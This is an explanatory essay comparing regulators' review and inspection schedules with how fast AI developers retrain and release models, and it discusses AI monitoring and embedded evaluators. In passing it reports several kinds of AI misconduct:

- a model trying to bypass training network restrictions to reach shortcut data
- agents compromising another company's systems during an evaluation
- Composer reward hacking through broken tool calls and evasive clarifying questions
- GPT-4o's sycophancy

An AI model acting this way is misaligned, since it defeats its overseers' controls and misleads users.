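# Regulatory review schedules and the pace of AI model development

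## Review schedules, model changes and the gap between them

Regulators of dangerous or complicated products work largely to a schedule. Before a company may run a reactor, sell an aircraft or market a medicine, an official body spends months or years examining the design and the evidence for its safety. Inspectors then return at intervals to check that the company still makes and runs what was approved. This arrangement suits products that change little between reviews. A reactor that passed its review in spring is much the same in autumn, and an owner who wants to alter it has to follow rules for doing so.

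AI developers may alter a model within hours and release a new one within weeks, and their own staff often use a model for work well before the public can. No step in this process closely matches an aircraft leaving the factory. Whether inspectors can handle AI models, and whether stationing them inside the company helps, depends on what changes during a model's development and which of the regulator's delays causes the harm.

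### From pretraining to release

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers set the weights through a training run, a single continuous process of adjustment that can last from hours to months, rather than choosing them one by one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the long safety document published with the model, gives enough detail to follow a single model through the process. Development began with pretraining, in which software feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights to make it better at predicting what comes next. Anthropic used text from the public internet, other public and private datasets, and synthetic text from earlier models. Training on this scale requires a great deal of hardware.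 OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, used more than 100,000 specialised processors for the training run behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

A newly pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, much of it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. That behaviour may not be what the developer wanted. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records of Mythos Preview's training and found that in about 0.05% of episodes the model had tried to get round the training environment's network restrictions to download data that gave it a shortcut. It had succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. These violations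 happened during training, before there was a product for a regulator to review.

At various points in a training run, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint (Anthropic calls it a "snapshot"). Each checkpoint is a working model that staff can test or use. Two checkpoints from the same run may behave differently, so Anthropic reports most of its test results for the final snapshot and marks the exceptions. A developer can also adapt an existing model with a shorter training run, called a fine-tune, for instance on the company's own code.

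The next stage is internal deployment, in which a developer's own staff or automated systems use a model, often before release. Anthropic had usually let employees use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Signs of unusual ability in Mythos Preview worried the company enough that it added a 24-hour review. During that time, it kept the first usable version away from internal tools that let a model act by itself, such as those that write and run code, while staff from several teams ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended proceeding. Research leaders agreed, and internal use began on February 24. A few dozen significant incidents followed, nearly all involving early versions. Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response, so by March employees were using a somewhat different model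 from the one approved in February.

Researchers define internal deployment differently. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, limit it to systems available only inside the developing organisation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) deliberately departs from that definition and counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, even if customers can also use it. The wider definition is more useful for questions of timing, because a developer can keep changing its in-house version after releasing a fixed one to customers. The verb "deploy" is also ambiguous. Most of the definitions surveyed in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) can be read to cover more than public or commercial release.

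Release means making a model available to people outside the developer. Anthropic released Mythos Preview on April 7, six weeks after it began using the model internally, and only to a limited group of partners for defensive computer security work.

Changes also continue after release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company corrected the results of a misconfigured health evaluation on September 22 and added an appendix on September 29 about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. The weights may have been identical on both dates, but an always-on agent presents different risks from an assistant that waits for questions. *Path to Astra* (2026) records that OpenAI had already restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions on August 28, six days before Astra's release. An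 inspector who asks to examine "the model" therefore has to specify both the checkpoint and how it is being used.

### Three durations

People who call regulators slow may mean any of three durations. Review time runs from a complete submission to the reviewer's decision. The inspection interval is the time between scheduled examinations of the same firm or site. Response time runs from the start of a problem until somebody stops it, including the time before anyone notices.

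A town's health department might take two months to license a new restaurant kitchen and then visit it once a year. If six diners fell ill one evening and called the department, an inspector could close the kitchen by noon the next day. Licensing takes longer because officials have to judge in advance everything that might go wrong, and a mistaken approval could stand for years. To close the kitchen, they need only one alarming fact and the legal power to act on it, and a mistaken closure would cost the owner a few days' takings.

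The response depended on diners noticing the problem and telephoning. Without their calls, it might not have come until the next annual visit. Internal deployment resembles a kitchen that feeds only its own staff. Kwon and Casper point out that a released model generates signals regardless of what its developer discloses, because users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, whereas a model in internal use generates none. A regulator with the power to stop such a model within an hour might still learn of a problem months late.

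A short review also doesn't guarantee a short response time. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview in 24 hours, far less time than a nuclear regulator would take to review a reactor. It reported that the check missed the most concerning behaviours, which surfaced only in later monitored use. Anthropic attributed this partly to haste, which drew attention to the most blatant failures, and partly to the rarity of the behaviours. Arithmetic supports the second explanation. If a behaviour has probability *p* in any one response, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* responses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In internal use, fewer than 0.01% of responses included attempts to circumvent restrictions. At exactly that rate, a tester needs about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing one. For clearly dishonest acts, which Anthropic put below 0.0002%, the figure is about 1.5 million. Even these figures are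 optimistic, because they assume that the test resembles real work, and Anthropic found its longest and most realistic tasks hard to imitate.

The most explicit target for response time comes from a developer, OpenAI. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated detectors that watch a model's internal activity as it produces text and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after this system surfaces concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, on-call staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise the company expects them to pause the work. The two targets together allow up to an hour between the system surfacing the activity and a pause.

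However, the hour begins when the monitoring detects something, which may be well after the behaviour started. Monitoring also covers only what the company has connected to it, so the 30-minute target is no help with anything else. OpenAI built the current system after an incident in which its agents, during a security evaluation, compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Until then, its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had left out some training runs and other uses in which models had tools.

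### The pacing problem

Lawyers have an older name for this general worry, the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), a chapter of Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). He claimed that technology changes at an accelerating pace while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down, leaving some technologies under obsolete rules and others with no real rules. He quotes an earlier version of the complaint from 1986, when the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to the United States Congress, wrote that technological change was "now outpacing the legal structure".

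One of the two faults he identifies is that lawmakers write rules as if circumstances will not change. In 1990 Congress set a scale of duties for American states based on how far their air exceeded the ozone limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the scale no longer made sense, and years of legal work followed.

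The institutions are also at fault. Legislatures tend to act after a crisis and then leave the subject alone for years. Agencies must produce more and more analysis before they can issue a rule, and courts follow precedent. A 1958 law banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon had reason to think that at least half of all chemicals might do so at very high doses, but Congress did not amend the law until 1996.

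That 38-year delay is the time needed to rewrite a rule, which is not one of the three durations above. An inspector can still close a kitchen overnight under an old rule that still works. Another of Marchant's cases is closer to response time. In 2001 an American appeals court, ruling on whether Microsoft had competed unfairly, observed that the conduct had happened six years earlier, "an eternity in the computer industry", and that any remedy would apply to a market that had since changed.

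This is suggestive evidence at best for a general law of regulatory lag. Marchant calls his examples anecdotal and acknowledges that scholars dispute how much rulemaking has slowed. His figures for the speed of technology count transistors, patents, gene sequences and the like, which measure how much technology there is but give little indication of how quickly any one rule goes out of date. He also grants that slowness can be an advantage. Early rules may lock in an inferior technology, and in the early lawsuits over silicone breast implants, judges and juries had to rule on safety before scientists had adequate data.

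His first fault does apply to AI with some force. Kwon and Casper describe a hypothetical system that its developer assesses in January and then changes daily through February, with fine-tuning, new tools and new tasks. Each change looks minor, but by March their combined effect may have altered what the system can do, and the January assessment would then be out of date. Mythos Preview changed in a similar way over the six weeks before its release.

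Marchant saw two ways to close the gap, slowing the technology or making the law more adaptable. Judging from history, he thought the first highly unlikely. (OpenAI did voluntarily pause some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026.) His proposals for more adaptable law include compulsory periodic reviews and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. He acknowledges that California's two-yearly review of its electric car mandate let officials adjust to what manufacturers could achieve but also brought instability and strategic manoeuvring. For AI he has since favoured "soft law", meaning standards and commitments without legal force. *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* argues that soft law, despite its serious flaws, is possibly better than every alternative.

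### What presence might change

Continuous presence puts the examiner next to the work, without changing the speed of the technology or of lawmaking. Nuclear regulators have long done this with resident inspectors, government inspectors who normally work at the regulated site. AI developers have begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company under an agreement with it and have no government powers. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic admitted six researchers from the non-profit METR in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November to admit teams from four organisations.

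An evaluator's presence on site shortens the inspection interval to almost nothing, but its effect on response time is much less certain. An on-site evaluator may hear of an incident the same morning, ask the engineer who saw it, and look at the checkpoint before the next one replaces it. But the examination itself takes as long inside the building as outside. Suppose a company makes one significant change a day and an evaluator needs two days to understand each. After 30 days, the evaluator has examined 15 changes and has 15 waiting, however good the access.

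In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that six people with employee-level access at Anthropic will receive as many documents as an employee does and spend most of their capacity keeping up. He bases this on experience with security audits and gives no measurements.

Continuously present evaluators may shorten the time between the start of a problem and the moment someone stops it, or models may still change faster than anyone can examine the changes. This depends first on how many changes there are. Much also depends on whether evaluators must examine every change or can pick out the few that matter, and on who may order a halt.

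## How often AI developers change their models

A developer may replace the model behind a product several times a day, release a new flagship every month or two, and pretrain a new model even less often. The frequent changes tend to be small, though a small change can have large effects. Developers publish much more about their releases than about the training before them.

### Changes within hours

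Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company explains how it can release an improved version of Composer, its model for writing and editing code, as often as every five hours.

Developers mostly train coding models in software that simulates a programmer's computer. Simulating the programmer is much harder, so Cursor also trains its Composer model on the reactions of real customers.

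Each cycle begins with the checkpoint that customers are using. Software in the editor records how they respond to Composer's work, and Cursor gathers billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from these exchanges. It converts the customers' reactions into rewards and uses these to adjust all of the model's weights. Cursor then runs automated tests, including one called CursorBench, to check whether the changes have unexpectedly made the model significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and collects customers' reactions to it for the next cycle.

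Cursor updates its model quickly partly because the method works best when the model learns from reactions to its own current output. With a week-long cycle, Cursor would be training its current model on reactions to the previous week's model. This would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

The same cycle can also reinforce faults. In reward hacking, training makes a model better at collecting rewards without making it better at the task. Jackson and colleagues report two cases. The first involved the tools Composer calls to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Discarded examples couldn't count against the model, so Composer learned to issue deliberately broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The team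 doesn't explain how it noticed the problem.

Monitoring caught the other exploit. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Because a question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, any one of these exchanges could look reasonable. But the share of exchanges with edits was falling, and Jackson and colleagues report that it drops steeply if nobody intervenes. They changed the reward to stabilise it.

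They argue that real customers make reward hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas a programmer who wants working code will complain, and the developer will learn of the fault. This argument is persuasive for faults that quickly annoy a programmer, but much less so for faults that users never see or that they enjoy.

### Changes within days

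In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

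The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small group of users who tried the new version with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who spend time with each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company weighed the testers' vague unease against the favourable results and decided to launch the update.

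OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the company could tell from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came a little over three days after the rollout began.

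Those few days were fast even for OpenAI, which had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, or roughly one every ten weeks. The company had expected this update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it proactively. Afterwards it concluded that no launch is small, and promised to treat concerns about behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when the measurements look good.

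### Releases and the weeks between them

Developers release new models less often than updates like these, but still within weeks of one another. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and GPT-6 Astra 210 days later, on September 3. It released three other main models in between, so the mean interval was about 52 days. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of the last of these three, GPT-5.6 Sol, on June 26. If OpenAI released that model around the same date, the first three intervals averaged about 47 days and the final one was about 69. OpenAI paused some of its training during the final interval.

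Anthropic's sequence also started on February 5, with Claude Opus 4.6, and continued on April 7 with the limited release of Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives both dates. Mythos 5 followed in June. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on September 22, the same day METR published its pre-release evaluation of the model. These four releases span 229 days, a mean interval of 76 days. The actual mean is shorter because Anthropic released other models in between. If there were two others, it would be 46 days, close to OpenAI's. Anthropic had also published a system card for Haiku 5.5 by early November.

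The mean interval between releases therefore depends heavily on which models one counts as main releases. It also gives a cheaper version of an existing model the same weight as a much more capable model, although an evaluator has far more to examine in the more capable one.

### Pretraining and the largest runs

Few of these releases require training a model from scratch. A developer can repeat the later stages of training on a pretrained model, as OpenAI describes doing for each GPT-4o update. Pretraining and the largest reinforcement learning runs take far more computing power and may last for months, so a developer has good reason to do them less often.

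In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic's pace of development. It covered three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and gives some evidence of how often the company finishes large training runs. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models' training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October, so a new model was ready every month or two.

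Each run may have taken longer than the month or two between completions, because runs can overlap. A developer that starts a three-month run every month will complete one every month once the first has finished. Completion dates also don't show how much of a model was new, since two runs may begin from the same pretrained weights.

### Do developers train a new model every week?

The claim that AI companies carry out "weekly training runs" is plausible for small runs but undocumented for the largest. OpenAI says that it often tests many minor adjustments to the training process separately before combining them in one update. This implies that each new version involves many short runs, but the company gives no figure. Cursor's five-hour cycle is faster than weekly, but it is arguably a single long training run with frequent checkpoints, because each cycle continues from the weights that the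 last one produced. The phrase "as often as every five hours" also describes what the system can do, and Cursor has not published a log showing how often it did so.

The best public evidence on the largest training runs is Anthropic's three completion dates, which suggest that these runs finish months apart. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a calendar of its training runs or a record of how often it replaces the checkpoint its staff use. Outsiders can find the exact day a model was released, but they can't tell how many versions employees worked with before it.

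Even a complete list of checkpoints would overstate the number of changes that matter for safety. Cursor could produce about 34 a week if each took five hours. Jackson and colleagues describe the feedback as noisy and say they need large batches of it to see progress, so two neighbouring checkpoints may be hard to tell apart. In their A/B test of Composer 1.5 versions, the retrained model's edits survived in customers' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are useful to a business, but an evaluator who repeated every safety test 34 times a week would mostly be measuring noise.

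Outside evaluators test one version of a model and use the results to judge related versions. In February 2025, for example, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which it had received a week before the model's release.

Small changes can still add up, as they do in Kwon and Casper's hypothetical system. Suppose the share of Composer's responses containing an edit fell by half a percentage point with each checkpoint. Someone comparing one checkpoint with the next probably wouldn't notice, but after a week the share would have fallen by 17 points. An evaluator therefore has to compare the current model with the last one examined thoroughly, as well as with its immediate predecessor. Some important changes involve no new checkpoint. OpenAI's first correction to GPT-4o, for example, changed the system prompt but not the weights.

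### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The frequency of updates gives little idea of how much a model changes in a month. The most thorough outside attempt to measure this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff on the project between August 12 and October 29. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The project was separate from the arrangement that embedded METR evaluators at Anthropic in October.

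The team had access to an unusual amount of private material. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of it, which lists test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute (the computing power used in training), staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this and would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The conclusion rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single number. Since October 2025 that number had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps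 News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's plainer summary that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

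Acceleration can be measured by comparing the slope of the scores before and after a chosen date, but the result can depend heavily on that date. Forecasting AI Futures describes an earlier analysis in which Anthropic made this comparison with its scores up to Mythos Preview. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. Moving the break one model later, to Opus 4.6, raised the factor to 4.28, because the second slope then depended almost entirely on a single jump of about eight points in two months.

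Looking only at released models, one could also argue that that jump, Mythos Preview, was a one-off and that the underlying rate had not changed. Mowshowitz considers this a valid claim about the public data but thinks the scores of the later internal models rule it out. Including those scores raised the estimate from the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card to METR's 1.9. If he is right, people outside Anthropic lacked the strongest evidence of acceleration because the company had not released those models.

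The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it acknowledged that other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures that April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Reasoning models were in use well before October 2025, so they may explain an earlier acceleration but are a weaker explanation for a further doubling after that date.

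Anthropic's employees report much larger effects on their own work. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers and partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them.

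Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* roughly estimates that if AI made staff work as though they were four times faster, overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, since computing power and other limits would remain. Its author guessed in spring 2026 that staff were working only about 1.55 times faster. If 80% of METR's doubling comes from AI, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, which by Redwood's estimate would require staff to work slightly more than four times faster. Either AI became far more useful to Anthropic's researchers between spring and autumn, or one of these estimates is far too high or too low.

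Outsiders can do little to settle the matter, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since a full account of the acceleration might add to it. The redactions still leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR reported disagreement within its team.

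Access to private evidence has changed the assessment in at least one case. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, where Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

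The rate of progress could double without doubling the number of releases, because Anthropic could instead make each release a bigger step. Either way, a review held every six months would now have to cover about 11 months of progress at the old rate, or 8 to 18 months across METR's wider range. During the 11-week study, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and finished training at least one of the unreleased models METR was assessing.

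## How long approval and inspection take in nuclear power, aviation and medicines

American regulators seldom approve a new reactor, aircraft or medicine within six months. The usual target for a new medicine is about a year from submission. Recent reactor reviews have taken one and a half to four years, and a new aircraft typically takes at least five. These figures are not directly comparable, because each agency starts counting at a different point and companies spend much of the time running their own tests and answering questions.

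### Reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. Its design certification approves a reactor design without tying it to a site, so power companies can later use the design without reopening questions the NRC has settled. NuScale, an Oregon company, sought certification for a small reactor that cools its core by natural circulation. According to the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design*, the application ran to 12,000 pages, with more than two million further pages for the NRC to audit.

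The NRC received NuScale's application on January 6, 2017. The agency's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design* gives the date each later stage ended.

| Stage | Finished | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the application is complete enough to review | March 23, 2017 | 2.5 months |
| Phase 1: preliminary safety report, and questions to NuScale | April 16, 2018 | 13 months |
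| Phases 2 and 3: safety report with some points still open, and the advisory committee's review of it | July 12, 2019 | 15 months |
| Phase 4: safety report with no open points | December 12, 2019 | 5 months |
| Phase 5: second review by the advisory committee | July 31, 2020 | 7.5 months |
| Phase 6: final safety report | August 28, 2020 | 1 month |

NRC staff wrote the safety reports. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, gave a second opinion on them.

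The NRC's review of NuScale's reactor design took a little over 41 months from acceptance to final report, just inside the agency's 42-month schedule. NuScale still had no certification, because a design certification is a regulation and the NRC had to complete the rulemaking. The Department of Energy expected the NRC to finish by August 2021, but the NRC published the rule in January 2023, six years after the application arrived.

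The NRC and NuScale worked in parallel during the 42 months, so the time can't be divided cleanly between them. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) describes an application that was unfinished when it arrived. NuScale had not completed the piping design and did the calculations while the NRC reviewed the rest. The application also lacked test results for a valve in the emergency cooling system. NuScale ran those tests in the middle of the review, and they led to numerous design changes that both sides then had to analyse.

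NuScale also took time to answer the NRC's questions. The NRC proposed a 30-day limit for replies, but NuScale asked for 60 days, and met the 60-day limit about 70% of the time on the main application. The late answers often concerned the hardest issues, and some of them kept the NRC from fully completing the second phase for key chapters, such as those on how the reactor behaves in an accident. Near the end, another design change by NuScale delayed the advisory committee's second review by more than five weeks.

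The NRC's staff also found faults in their own work. They had split the application among specialist branches, and reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to overall safety, so some spent a lot of effort on low-risk matters. They sometimes sent formal written questions when looking through NuScale's documents first might have been better. The agency also used more staff time than it had estimated.

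TerraPower's review went faster. In March 2024 the company applied for a permit to build a sodium-cooled reactor near an old coal plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC accepted the application that May and planned a 27-month review. The NRC (2025) announced on December 1, 2025, that its staff had finished the safety evaluation a month ahead of an already shortened schedule. The agency's commissioners then had to decide whether the staff's work supported a permit, and the NRC (2026) announced on March 4, 2026, that they had authorised one. The technical review took about 18 months, and the whole process from filing to authorisation took about two years.

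TerraPower's *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit* credits the speed of the approval partly to the company's complete application and quick answers. TerraPower has an obvious interest in saying so, but an NRC official also thanked it for answering promptly, and NuScale's experience suggests the same.

The two approvals differ, so these cases don't show that the NRC has become more than twice as fast. NuScale's certification approved a design for any number of future plants, while TerraPower's permit lets it build one plant based on a preliminary design. TerraPower must apply for a separate licence before running the plant, so it can postpone some questions that NuScale had to answer by 2020. NuScale's second application is a better comparison. The NRC approved its US460 design in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule, after a review of just under two years. The staff had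 a head start, however, because they had already studied the earlier version.

### The 18-month deadline

In May 2025, the White House's *Executive Order 14300* directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set itself binding deadlines. The agency must decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on any application to keep an existing one running. Each period starts with the first required step and stops only if the applicant fails to do its part. To enforce the deadlines, the order limits the hourly fees the NRC can recover from applicants.

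The NRC's current targets are the same length as the order's deadlines, at 18 months for most new reactor approvals and 12 for renewals, but they cover only the period from the acceptance of an application to the final safety evaluation. By that measure, TerraPower's review took about 18 months. The order counts the time to the final decision. If that period starts when the application is filed, TerraPower's case took about 24 months and would have missed the deadline by six. The NRC has introduced fee caps but has left binding deadlines for final decisions to a future rule.

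The order also gave the agency 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to rewrite its regulations. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that officials believed they were on target. By May 20, the agency had finished 5 of 27 planned rules and proposed another 7 (NRC, 2026). It proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight only in September (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Days later the chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an interview that the work would continue well into 2027, past the order's deadline (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

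The NRC did issue several narrower rules in the autumn. One governs contested hearings, in which opponents of a licence argue their case before a presiding officer. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that the rule sorts these hearings into tracks with strict completion dates, including one for applications on 18-month schedules and another mainly for those on 12-month schedules. It applies to proceedings announced from December 3. Another rule limits the advisory committee to reviews that the law requires and to safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that this rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments, and that the committee will no longer routinely receive licence renewals. The NRC had already renewed the Robinson plant's licence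 in under 12 months, its fastest renewal ever.

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer applies for one, often long before the first aircraft exists, and agrees with the FAA on which safety rules the design must meet. If a feature is too new for the existing rules, the FAA writes special conditions for it. They then agree on how the manufacturer will prove that the design meets each requirement, by calculation, laboratory test or test flight.

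The company does most of this work. FAA engineers and test pilots check the results, but the agency authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to make findings on its behalf. Once the FAA has certified the design, it separately approves the factory's production system, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

According to the FAA, a new type certificate usually takes five to nine years, and an amended one, which covers a new version of an existing design, takes three to five. Boeing applied in January 2012 to amend its 737 certificate for the 737 MAX and received approval in March 2017.

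These are development times, since for much of the period the company is still designing, building and testing the aircraft, and the FAA has nothing complete to review. FAA regulations allow for this by keeping an application for a large airliner open for five years, and most others for three. A manufacturer that needs longer may have to meet newer safety rules. Review time alone is much shorter than five years, but the FAA doesn't give a standard figure for it.

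### Medicines

A company must test a new medicine before applying to sell it. Laboratory and animal studies come first, and human trials may begin 30 days after the company submits its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency objects. According to the FDA, the first phase of trials usually involves 20 to 100 people and lasts several months. The second involves up to several hundred people and takes up to two years. The third, which tests for effectiveness and rarer side effects, involves 300 to 3,000 people and takes one to four years.

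The application contains the results of all this work, the proposed label and details of how the company will make the drug. FDA staff spend the first 60 days deciding whether it is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency then aims to decide within ten months, or within six if the drug gets priority because it could significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. That makes 12 or eight months from submission. The FDA aims to meet these goals for 90% of applications.

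During those months, doctors, statisticians, chemists and other specialists review the evidence, and inspectors may visit the factory and the trial sites. The agency sometimes asks an outside committee for advice. If the company sends a lot of new data, the FDA can extend its deadline by three months. If the evidence falls short, the agency sends a letter listing the faults. That letter ends the review, and the company can take as long as it likes to fix the faults before a new review of two or six months begins. The ten-month goal therefore excludes much of the time a company spends fixing faults, whereas NuScale did this kind of work while the NRC's schedule was still running.

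In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers, which are meant to cut the final review to one or two months for drugs that serve national priorities such as domestic manufacturing. A team of senior staff meets to review the application instead of passing it between offices. The company also has to submit the manufacturing information and draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application, so the review is shorter partly because the FDA starts counting later.

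The first approval under the scheme came in December 2025, about two months into the review, for Augmentin XR, an antibiotic that doctors had known for more than 20 years. The aim was to produce it in the United States. In April 2026, the FDA approved Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill orforglipron within about two months of filing. This was a harder test of the scheme because the pill's active ingredient was new, but Lilly had already spent years studying it in large trials, which the voucher did not shorten.

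### Routine inspections

The NRC inspects most often of the three agencies, because its resident inspectors may examine something at an operating plant every working day. Specialist teams visit every few years to inspect areas such as engineering and fire protection. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to remove unnecessary burdens from this system, and the agency says it has since adjusted the intensity of its oversight to match the industry's safety performance.

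In aviation, the most frequent inspections are of the aircraft. The owner of a small private aeroplane must have a qualified mechanic inspect it every 12 months, and many aircraft that carry paying passengers also need an inspection every 100 flying hours. Airlines follow FAA-approved maintenance programmes, with light checks about every two months and a heavy check every few years. Most of these inspectors work for the owner or the airline. The FAA audits manufacturers separately, and does so more often where it sees more risk.

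American law used to require the FDA to inspect domestic drug factories at least once every two years. In 2012 Congress replaced this fixed interval with a schedule based on risk factors such as a factory's record and the kind of drug it makes. A factory that the agency considers low-risk may now go more than two years between inspections.

### Six releases in one review

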